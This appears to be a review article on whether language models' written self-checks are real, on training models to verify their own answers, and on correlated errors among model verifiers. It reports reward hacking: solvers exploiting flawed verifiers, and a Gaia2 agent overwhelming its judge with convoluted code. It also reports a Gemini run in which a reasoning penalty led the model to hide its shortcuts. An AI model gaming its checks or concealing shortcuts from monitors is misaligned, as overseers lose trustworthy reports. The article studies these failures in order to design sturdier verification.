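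A check can be real even if it only confirms a right answer. Casting out nines doesn't change a clerk's sum when the sum is right, but it is useful because it would have caught most wrong sums. A better test of whether a check is real is therefore whether it would have changed the answer if the earlier working had been wrong.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, ran a test of this kind. They slightly changed the numbers in one step of a trace, had the model answer immediately after that step, and measured how much its probability of giving the original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered. The score for the step is

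score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

Altering the steps is the most important test of whether a model uses its check. If a correct check follows wrong working, a model that uses the check should move back towards the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it has almost no effect on the answer. On a set of maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, scored 0.005 or less, an average change of at most half a percentage point. For Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one large model, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps did little harm to accuracy.

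They also studied cases where a trace contained a correct check but the model still followed the altered numbers to a wrong answer. Steering the activations at the checking steps led the model to the right answer in up to 51% of these cases.

The score may miss some useful steps. A step can matter because it suggests a strategy, and a small change to the step's numbers won't affect that strategy. And because the model has to answer straight away, a step that only becomes useful later may score close to zero.

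Changing strategy partway through a problem doesn't reliably make a model more accurate. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million reasoning traces from fairly small models during training on maths, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. About 6.3% of the traces contained a change of strategy, and these were generally less accurate than the others. Models may be more likely to change strategy on hard problems, so this doesn't prove that the changes themselves do harm.

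### Written checks that do have an effect

The same researchers found that reconsidering can help when a model has been uncertain about an answer. Prompting a model to reconsider such answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 8.4 points. Phan and colleagues found that models recovered from more planted errors when the word "Wait" was added each time a model was about to end its trace.

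Written doubt can also reflect real uncertainty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked how early two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, settled on an answer. They used probes to predict the final answer from the activations partway through a trace, and they also interrupted the trace and made the model answer immediately. For comparison, another language model read the text so far and identified which answer, if any, the trace had reached.

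On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes could often predict the final answer long before the reader could. The models had in effect settled on an answer but kept writing as if they were still working it out. On GPQA, the set of very hard science questions, the probes and the reader got better at predicting R1's answer at about the same rate, so the written steps seem to have helped produce the answer. GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference between the two tests.

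Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes' prediction shifted a lot. However, Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results when they tested whether the words and the shifts came at the same point. A trace with several expressions of doubt is therefore fair evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but a particular "wait" may not mark where it changed its answer. This fits Zhao and colleagues' results, because a model can be uncertain overall and still write individual checks that don't affect its answer.

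### Google's accidental penalty

Training can weaken the connection between what a model does and what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

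A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and training can reinforce both. Google gives this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

If training favours traces that look carefully checked, a model may learn to write phrases that sound like checking, whether or not they affect its answer, unless something such as a reward for honest self-assessment counteracts this. Training a robot policy to score well with a monitor carries the same risk.

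### What a written audit can prove

A written audit can prove that an answer is right if its steps are enough on their own. For example, the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21 proves that no number larger than 21 divides both 462 and 1,071. The proof is valid whatever happened inside the system that wrote it, even if the equation was decorative in Zhao and colleagues' sense and played no part in producing the answer.

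The audit can't prove how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation described carrying the one, but the model had added the numbers another way. R1-32B's trace about the ducks led to $20, but its answer was $18. A trace that mentions no shortcuts also doesn't prove that the model took none.

A trace is stronger evidence when the model could not have found the answer without writing. A network with a fixed number of layers probably can't follow a ball through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles in one pass, so if it gets the answer right, the tokens it wrote must have carried some of the intermediate results. They most likely did so in the way they appear to, but confirming this requires an experiment, such as changing one written position of the ball and seeing whether the final answer changes to match.

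An auditor can test a written check in a similar way, by planting errors in the working before it and measuring what share the model still accepts. This share is the false acceptance rate for that kind of error. It will probably be lower than the rate for the model's own mistakes, because models recover from planted errors much more often than from natural ones.

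## Can a model be trained to check its own work?

A model that hasn't been trained to check its work may improve or worsen an answer when it reviews it, but developers can reward a model for checking well. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to score finished answers to maths word problems, so they could generate many answers with a solver and keep the highest-scoring one. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to score each step of a solution. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, which used reinforcement learning to make a model's second attempt at a problem better than its first. None of these methods rewarded a solver simply for judging its own answers correctly, because the first two used scorers separate from the solver and SCoRe rewarded better answers.

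### Rewarding only the verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did exactly that. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained two copies of each on the same maths problems. One copy earned a reward only when its answer matched the known one. The other earned nothing for solving problems, only for judging its own answers. Each step of its training went as follows:

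1. The model answers a batch of problems, several times each.
2. A fixed program compares the answers with the known ones and labels them right or wrong.
3. The researchers drop unreadable answers and problems that the model got wrong every time. From the rest they pick equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
4. The model reads a problem with one of these answers and judges whether it is right. It earns a reward if its verdict matches the label.

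The equal numbers of right and wrong answers matter because a model could otherwise earn rewards without checking anything. If 80% of the answers were right, a model that accepted all of them would be rewarded 80% of the time.

To measure judging, the researchers had each model assess maths solutions by a different model, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek.

| Model size | Before training | After answer training | After checking training |
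|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in judging answers. Their two smaller models support this: answer training left the smallest no better at judging and made the middle one worse. But it raised the largest model's judging accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 5.0 for checking training, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Their conclusion may therefore hold only for small models, and they didn't have the computing power to test anything larger.

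Checking training also taught the models to solve problems. On average across six sets of maths problems, the checking-trained copies got 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% right, in order of size, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the answer-trained ones. The checking-trained copies also wrote less, with the largest using an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, versus 4,458 for the answer-trained version.

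A model rewarded only for judging answers probably learned to solve problems because judging involved solving them. In Chen and colleagues' setup, the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but not the reasoning trace, and the usual way to check a bare answer to a maths problem is to work the problem out. *S²R* (2025) reports that existing models, when asked to verify an answer, mostly solved the problem again and compared results. The researchers had to ask explicitly for checks that didn't re-solve it. Re-solving could also explain why the asymmetry shrinks with size, because a judge that relies on it judges better when it can solve more problems.

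The comparison with answer training is also less impressive than it looks, at least for the smallest model, because answer training gave that model little improvement to match. With voting among 32 answers, the model got 52.2% of the MATH-500 problems right before either kind of training, 54.2% after answer training and 55.2% after checking training.

Chen and colleagues think the traces became shorter because the models had learned when a check was worthwhile. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the 7-billion-parameter models to continue. The checking-trained copy reached the right answer more often than either the original model or the answer-trained copy. This is better evidence of real checking than the shorter traces, though models recover from inserted errors much more easily than from their own.

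### Training both abilities together

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, train one model to solve problems and judge its own answers at the same time. Each batch mixes new problems with the model's recent answers. They leave out older answers because the model no longer makes the mistakes found in them.

As the model improves, most of its answers become right, so accepting everything becomes a good strategy. Chen and colleagues deal with this by picking equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but Zhang and colleagues change the reward instead. Suppose the model has answered a problem *G* times, with *G*<sub>c</sub> correct answers and *G*<sub>i</sub> incorrect ones. A judgement then earns

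- 2*G*<sub>i</sub>/*G* for accepting a correct answer,
- 2*G*<sub>c</sub>/*G* for rejecting an incorrect answer, and
- nothing for a wrong verdict.

If six of eight answers are correct, a judge earns 0.5 points for accepting a correct one and 1.5 for rejecting an incorrect one. A perfect judge would earn 6 points over the eight answers, while a judge that accepted everything or rejected everything would earn 3. For any mixture of right and wrong answers, giving every answer the same verdict earns half as much as judging perfectly.

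Joint training improved problem solving on some benchmarks but not others. A jointly trained 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 43.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 37.7% for a copy trained only on answers, but both scored 87.0% on MATH-500.

The judging results need to be compared with the accuracy of giving every solution the same verdict, which Zhang and colleagues don't do. Their 7-billion-parameter model judged its own MATH-500 solutions with 87.2% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for the model it started from. But about 84% of the trained model's solutions were right, so accepting every solution would have scored about 84%. The smaller model judged its AIME 2024 solutions with 56.7% accuracy, but it got only 43% of these problems right, so rejecting every solution would have scored about the same.

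A weak judge can still be useful in a vote. Zhang and colleagues had each model answer 16 times and gave extra weight to answers the model rated as probably right. The smaller model scored 57.7% on AIME 2024 this way, compared with 52.0% with a simple majority vote. The weighted vote uses the judge's probability rather than a yes-or-no verdict, so the judge only has to rate right answers somewhat higher than wrong ones. On AIME 2025, however, the larger model did better with a simple majority vote.

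Chen and colleagues found that alternating between periods of training on solving and periods of training on judging worked better than mixing the two in every step. With mixing, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.2%, less than with answer training alone. With alternation, it averaged 40.3%. Alternating takes extra computation, so some of this gain may come from more training.

### A reward for admitting errors

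In these experiments, a program could label every answer because each problem had a known result. A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with a known result, and its conclusion can be true even if its reasoning is wrong. A proof assistant can check a proof written in a formal language, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write and assess such proofs. The researchers first trained a verifier to assess them. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and had mathematical experts grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then give a score *s*′. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where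 *s* was the experts' score.

A verifier could earn this reward in full even if the faults it reported were not real. For example, if a proof deserved 0 because its third line divides by zero, a verifier that gave it 0 but blamed a sound fifth line would still earn the full reward. The researchers therefore had experts also grade the verifier's written analyses on whether the faults were real and justified the score. They used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, a model that judges the verifier's analysis, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade so that an invented fault could cancel the reward for a correct score.

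The average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But the grades came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high grades from it, so grades from experts would have been better evidence.

Meta-verification works because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding one. If an analysis points to a division by zero in line three, a reader can check that line. No similar check can show that a proof in ordinary language has no faults, so a verdict of "correct" is based on not finding any.

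The next stage was to train the solver, using the verifier's score as the reward. The researchers noticed that when the solver had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for accurate self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score is (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*, where *s*′ is now the score the solver gives its own proof, *s* is the verifier's score for that proof, and *m* is the meta-verifier's grade for the solver's analysis. The whole reward is zero if the response is in the wrong format. The table gives the reward in several cases, assuming that *m* is 1 whenever the self-assessment is accurate.

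| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete | 1.00 |
| 1 | Fundamentally flawed | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Minor errors, correctly identified | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Complete | At most 0.50 |
| 0 | Fundamentally flawed, with the real flaw identified | 0.24 |
| 0 | Complete | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw earns 0.24 instead of nothing, but fixing it earns 1. The solver therefore does best by looking for faults, fixing what it can and reporting the rest. If it must call a proof either complete or fatally flawed, and the proof has probability *p* of being complete, then calling it complete earns 0.24*p* on average from the second term and calling it flawed earns at most 0.24(1 − *p*). Calling it complete is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Because this threshold is fairly low, the reward discourages false confidence without making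 the solver cautious.

### Automatic labels and 64 checks

As the solver improved, its errors became harder for experts to spot, and grading took longer. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labels:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier examines it several times, and the fault counts as real if most of these reviews confirm it.
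3. If enough of the harshest analyses survive this review, the proof receives their score.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

This process completely replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give a figure. The fourth step is the weak point. If the verifier can't detect a certain kind of error, the process labels proofs containing it as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept them.

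For the hardest problems, a single model both writes and checks proofs. It starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It then picks the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that identify faults, and writes a new version for each pair. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

If each check has only a 10% chance of detecting a particular flaw, and the checks are independent, all 64 will miss it about one time in 850. But if the model cannot detect the flaw at all, 64 checks are no better than one. The rule also rejects many correct proofs. If each check wrongly finds a flaw in a correct proof 1% of the time, only about 53% of correct proofs will pass all 64.

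Mathematical experts graded the proofs that scored highest in this search. The system earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). These grades are stronger evidence than the results graded by DeepSeek's own verifier, such as a comparison with GPT-5.

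Shao and colleagues don't separate the effect of the self-assessment reward from that of the verifier and the extensive search. The scores show that the whole system works, but not how much the solver gained from learning to admit errors.

### What later systems kept

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which describes NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 IMO, provides some evidence on that question. The team largely followed DeepSeek's rewards but reduced the weight on self-assessment from 0.24 to zero. Official IMO graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

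A system can therefore reach this level without a reward for admitting errors. But NVIDIA still included checking in the training. One of the system's three models learned by imitation from about 415,000 examples, including 236,360 checks of proofs and 52,016 reviews of such checks.

Moshkov and colleagues also tested all three models as verifiers on 300 proofs, accepting a proof only if all eight judgements gave it full marks.

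| Model | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| After reinforcement learning on writing proofs | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| After imitation of proofs and checks | 4.5% | 69.1% |

The model in the second row was not rewarded for checking proofs, but learning to write them still changed how it judged them. It passed far fewer wrong proofs and rejected far more right ones, so it became stricter but not more accurate overall. The exact rates are uncertain because the set contained many difficult proofs, and a jury of three other companies' models decided which were right.

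A strict verifier suits this kind of search because accepting a wrong proof stops the search, while rejecting a right one usually means the system works on that proof again. The final system required 16 full marks from the two stricter models, which lowered the false acceptance rate to 1.1% and raised the false rejection rate to 81.3%. Accepting proofs with 14 full marks would have raised the false acceptance rate to 17%.

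Even unanimous judgements could be wrong. In one test, every model judged a proof eight times and gave it full marks each time, although the proof relied on a false symmetry and a counterexample disproved its result. During the IMO, the system's own verifier estimated a total of about 32 points, and the outside jury later gave the proofs a similar total. The two extra points came from the problems on which the official graders gave one point each.

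A comparison of 11 leading models also suggests that better solvers are stricter judges. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 expert-labelled proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. For 31 problems, it compared how well each model wrote proofs with how well it judged them. The models' rankings for solving correlated at 0.78 with their rankings for rejecting wrong proofs, at −0.49 with those for accepting right proofs, and at only 0.21 with those for judging overall. GPT-5.5, the best solver, rejected 95 valid proofs in the full set, 94 of them because it treated something minor as a serious error.

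Claude Opus 4.8 made the opposite mistake. It accepted 62% of the invalid proofs but rejected fewer than 4% of the valid ones. Newer models have replaced both, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

The loophole that DeepSeek closed also appears in these results. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave reasons that matched the experts' for only 55.1%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had wrong or incomplete reasons.

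Kong and colleagues then trained their own verifier from a 35-billion-parameter model and compared the two kinds of reward. On 94 held-back examples, the verifier accepted 32.7% of invalid proofs when they rewarded only its verdict and 27.9% when they also rewarded its reasons, with almost no change in false rejections. This supports DeepSeek's method, but the difference is only a few proofs.

The experts had labelled mostly difficult proofs, many of them wrong, and training on these made the verifier reject too many proofs. The researchers therefore had models repair wrong proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added the repaired versions as examples of correct work. With this change and a rule that eight checks must all agree, the final verifier accepted 15.0% of invalid proofs and rejected 20.6% of valid ones. On the same proofs, GPT-5.5's rates were 20.0% and 36.8%.

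### Does trained checking carry over to other subjects?

Most of the evidence suggests that the habit of careful checking doesn't spread from one subject to another, such as from arithmetic to maps or legal arguments, as easily in language models as it might in people. But few researchers have tested this directly. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their models on maths and left other subjects to future work.

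*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) offers indirect evidence. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on maths, coding, science, following instructions and using software tools. None of the copies was rewarded for checking. Each then judged its own answers in every subject except tool use, once from the final answer alone and once from the full reasoning.

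Copies that solved more problems tended to be better at judging from the answer alone (correlation 0.63) but worse at judging from the reasoning (−0.53). For example, after maths training, accuracy in judging from the full reasoning rose from 91.8% to 93.8% in maths but fell from 73.4% to 56.2% in science.

The copy trained to use tools is the main exception. Its accuracy in judging from full reasoning rose in all four subjects, from an average of 83.3% to 91.1%, although it wasn't trained on any of them. Its solving accuracy changed much less on most of these tests, so an easier mixture of answers probably doesn't explain the gain. The researchers suggest that using tools trains a model to examine the result of each action before taking the next. If so, training on tasks where the environment responds to mistakes may teach a more general habit of checking than training on final answers does.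 However, this result comes from one small model and needs to be replicated.

Training on all five kinds of task together had the opposite effect. That copy was among the best solvers, but its average accuracy in judging from reasoning fell to 58.1%, and its accuracy on instruction-following was 27.5%. The researchers attribute poor judging on such tasks to answers that don't carry out the good plan stated in the reasoning, which leads the judge to accept wrong answers. Accepting wrong answers can't explain a score of 27.5%, because about 93.5% of this copy's answers on the test were right. The copy must have rejected most of its right answers or failed to give a clear verdict.

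A trained verifier can also depend on the solver it learned from. Zhang and colleagues used an outside model, trained to score steps of maths solutions, to choose among their own models' answers. It did worse than a majority vote on most tests, even though the subject was still maths. They think their training had changed how their models wrote, so the solutions no longer resembled those the scorer had learned from. *Learning to Self-Verify* gives a more favourable result. Its judges had trained on their own answers but could also assess another model's.

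*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise recommends a general-purpose language model, GPT-OSS-120B, over specially trained verifiers for rewarding a certain kind of maths answer. The model reached 95% agreement in the researchers' test. Kong and colleagues' specialised verifier did better than general models, but the test proofs came from the collection it had trained for. These results suggest that special training helps when the verifier's work closely resembles its training examples.

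How models check their work also varies by subject. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), models mostly wrote programs to produce their answers in maths, but in physics and chemistry they used programs more to confirm results. The researchers identified checking partly by counting words typical of it, which doesn't show whether the checks were accurate.

### Solvers that learn to please the verifier

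When a solver trains against a verifier, it earns rewards for every answer the verifier accepts, including wrong ones, so a low average rate of false acceptance is less reassuring. A sound checker like Freivalds' algorithm limits the chance of accepting any given wrong answer, however the solver chose it. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a learned verifier's soundness is only empirical. It rests on tests with past answers, and training pushes the solver towards new ones.

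*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this effect in medicine and science, where a judge marks answers against a list of criteria. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, its scores rose sharply during training, but those from a panel of reference models rose much less and then levelled off. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the two sets of scores stayed close, but the panel still rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria that this judge newly marked as met in medicine, and 19% to 28% in science.

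The exploit can be quite crude. In *Gaia2* (2026), an AI agent learned to put increasingly complicated strings of code into its actions, which overwhelmed the language model judging the results and led it to accept failed attempts. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the output, but that check wouldn't necessarily stop a different exploit.

In these cases, other models or people had to decide the right score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task outside mathematics where a program can calculate the right score exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action by a computer system. The rules used ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and the model had to name the ones that determined each decision. Only 124,416 situations are possible,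 so the program can work out the correct answer for each decision.

The researchers trained the model with several deliberately flawed verifiers and tracked the true score throughout. One flawed verifier rewarded an explanation if the named features were enough to determine the decision, without penalizing irrelevant ones. The model learned to name almost every feature. In one case it named all three relevant features and five irrelevant ones, which gives a true score of about 0.55 out of 1.

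By the end of training, this verifier gave an average score of 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A model trained with the exact score reached an average of 0.871. Training with the flawed verifier gave worse results than training with the exact score in all ten repeat runs. The difference was statistically clear in seven, though its size varied a lot.

Another flawed verifier checked only whether the model's decision was right. The model learned almost nothing from it because every attempt soon earned full marks. The training method rewards attempts that score higher than the model's other attempts at the same problem, so the model has nothing to learn from when they all score the same, as happened in 137 of 150 training steps.

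Using a language model as a judge did no harm in this experiment. This doesn't contradict the results from medicine and science, because here the judge only read which features an explanation named, and a program did the rest. The model most clearly exploited a verifier that was a fixed, hand-written program. The outcome depended on whether the verifier gave too much credit for something the solver could easily learn to do.

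Developers can look for this kind of flaw before training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations with known true scores and counted how often it preferred the worse one, with ties counting as half. The verifier that ignored irrelevant features preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time, and the one that looked only at the decision did no better than chance. A verifier with random errors in 5% of the features it read preferred the worse explanation only 4.3% of the time. Most tasks don't have exact scores for comparison, so developers would need experts to grade a sample, as DeepSeek did.

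Another approach is to train a solver to write answers that a verifier can check reliably. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls a solver *checkable* if some verifier always accepts its correct solutions and no misleading argument can make that verifier accept a wrong one. The researchers propose leaving the solver unchanged and adding a translator that makes each solution easier to check without changing the final answer. Training for clarity then can't make the solver less accurate. But when the solver is wrong, the translator still has to argue for the wrong answer, so the verifier must be able to reject even a clear and persuasive argument.

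## How much does it matter that the checker is the same model?

The model that checks an answer can be the one that wrote it, a related model or a model from another company. We can compare these options by how much each improves the answers that get through. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) of New York University call this improvement *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy

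Suppose a solver is right 80% of the time and a verifier accepts 95% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 760 of the 800 right ones. If it also accepts half of the 200 wrong ones, 88.4% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 8.4 percentage points over the solver alone. If it accepts only a tenth of the wrong ones, 97.4% are right, a gain of 17.4 points.

Verifier gain also estimates how much accuracy will rise if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this on 144 pairs of solver and verifier, with up to ten attempts per question, and pairs with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more. But the estimate assumes that the solver sometimes gets each question right. If it always gets the same 20% of questions wrong, its accuracy will stay at 80% however often it retries. The verifier is then useful only if the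 system can decline to answer.

### Thirty-seven models on nine tasks

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. They used nine tasks, including Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school maths and general knowledge. Each verifier read a question and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and then called the answer correct or incorrect. They compared how well models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families.

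Self-verification gave the smallest gains. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest solvers, the gain was minimal when they judged their own answers, larger when they judged answers from other models in their family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers than weaker solvers did. They accepted a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers than weaker solvers did.

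The researchers then measured how similar the models' solutions were, using a separate network that converts text into numbers representing its meaning. The more similar the solver and verifier were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. The gain also shrank as similarity rose across model families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

A likely reason is that models often check an answer by solving the problem again, so a verifier that resembles the solver tends to make the same mistake and find that the answers match. This could also explain why strong solvers accept more of their own errors. Training has removed most of their occasional mistakes, so a larger share of those that remain may be ones they make every time.

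The comparison between families has two weaknesses. The DeepSeek models were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1, so some of the pairs counted as different families were closely related. Verifier gain also depends on the solver's accuracy. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and half of wrong ones adds 15.9 points to a solver with 40% accuracy, but only 2.3 points to one with 95% accuracy. A strong model therefore adds little when it judges its own answers, but it can add more across families, where it also judges much weaker solvers.

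Lu and colleagues suggest another explanation for the small gains: reasoning models already check their work while solving problems. Tie and colleagues gave the same explanation for DeepSeek-V3. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Counting these phrases is only a rough measure of real checking, though.

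Two experiments could help separate these explanations. In the first, a model would answer with its written reasoning switched off, then check its answers with it switched on. If checking during the original reasoning had left few errors for a later check to catch, most of the gain from the later check should return. If the model has stable blind spots, it should still pass many of its own errors. In the second, several equally capable models would judge the same wrong answers. If the model that wrote an answer passes it more often than the others do, the answer can't simply be hard for every model to judge.

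### Preference for one's own text

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the second one. They gave six fairly small vision-language models questions about medical images, then had every model judge wrong answers from all six. Each judgement took place in a new conversation that didn't reveal which model had written the answer. The researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was as a judge and how easily other models accepted its mistakes.

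All six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

A model can accept its own errors without recognising its own writing. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. The models seem to have accepted their own errors mainly because they were still prone to making them.

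Other researchers have studied *self-preference* by asking a model to choose between its own answer and another model's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models give fewer wrong answers but are more likely to favour their own answer when it is wrong. However, a judge that can't solve a problem may also choose a wrong answer that it didn't write.

To allow for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and repeated the comparison. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained, so most of it came from poor judgement on hard questions.

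The remaining difference was larger in some bigger models. On MMLU, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 53.9%, only 2.8 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The 72-billion-parameter version gave its own wrong answers an average of 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. This last estimate is fairly rough because the larger version got only 50 of the test questions wrong.

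The two experiments are compatible. Roytburg and colleagues' judges saw a better answer beside the wrong one, while Jin and colleagues' verifiers saw only one answer and could accept it if it matched their own mistaken conclusion.

### When two checks make the same mistake

Suppose a system accepts an answer only if two verifiers pass it, and each verifier passes half of the wrong answers. If their errors are independent, the system accepts a quarter of the wrong answers. If both verifiers pass the same wrong answers, the system still accepts half, and the second check adds nothing. Random choices guarantee that repeated checks with Freivalds' algorithm are independent, but somebody has to measure how much language models' errors overlap.

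For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 verdicts from 28 models on factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers that might be common misconceptions. They estimated an underlying correlation for each pair of verdicts, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the verdicts differ only because of each judge's overall leniency.

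When the same model gave a second verdict, the median correlation between the two was about 1, and a majority vote among three verdicts gained almost nothing. For open models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. In Li and Hai's statistical model, if two verifiers with that correlation each pass half of the wrong answers, both will pass about 35% of them.

Adding more voters doesn't solve this. Li and Hai prove that if every voter is right with probability *p*, and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

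Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)/√*ρ*)

as the number of voters grows. Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% to about 14% and no further, however many models vote. With independent errors, it would approach zero.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Some wrong options are probably more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than chance. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

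Recent tests in other subjects have found the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

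*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three models that judged the outcomes of bets on real events. Each was about 82% accurate, so a majority vote would have reached about 91% if their errors had been independent. The actual gain was smaller because their errors were correlated (0.53 to 0.69).

### A fresh context

The simplest way to make a check more independent is to start a new conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier output more favourably than identical output attributed to another model. A new conversation can remove the cue that the output is the model's own, along with the reasoning that led to the answer. But it can't remove a false belief stored in the model's parameters, as Jin and colleagues' results show.

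The benefit of a fresh context alone may be small. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The score combined how many errors a review found with how many of its complaints were correct. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%.

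A verifier with the same parameters as the solver can still have better information than the solver had. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. The verifier can compare multiple attempts and concentrate on a claim where they disagree. It can also look up a source, repeat a calculation, or follow a list of checks that people wrote after earlier failures.

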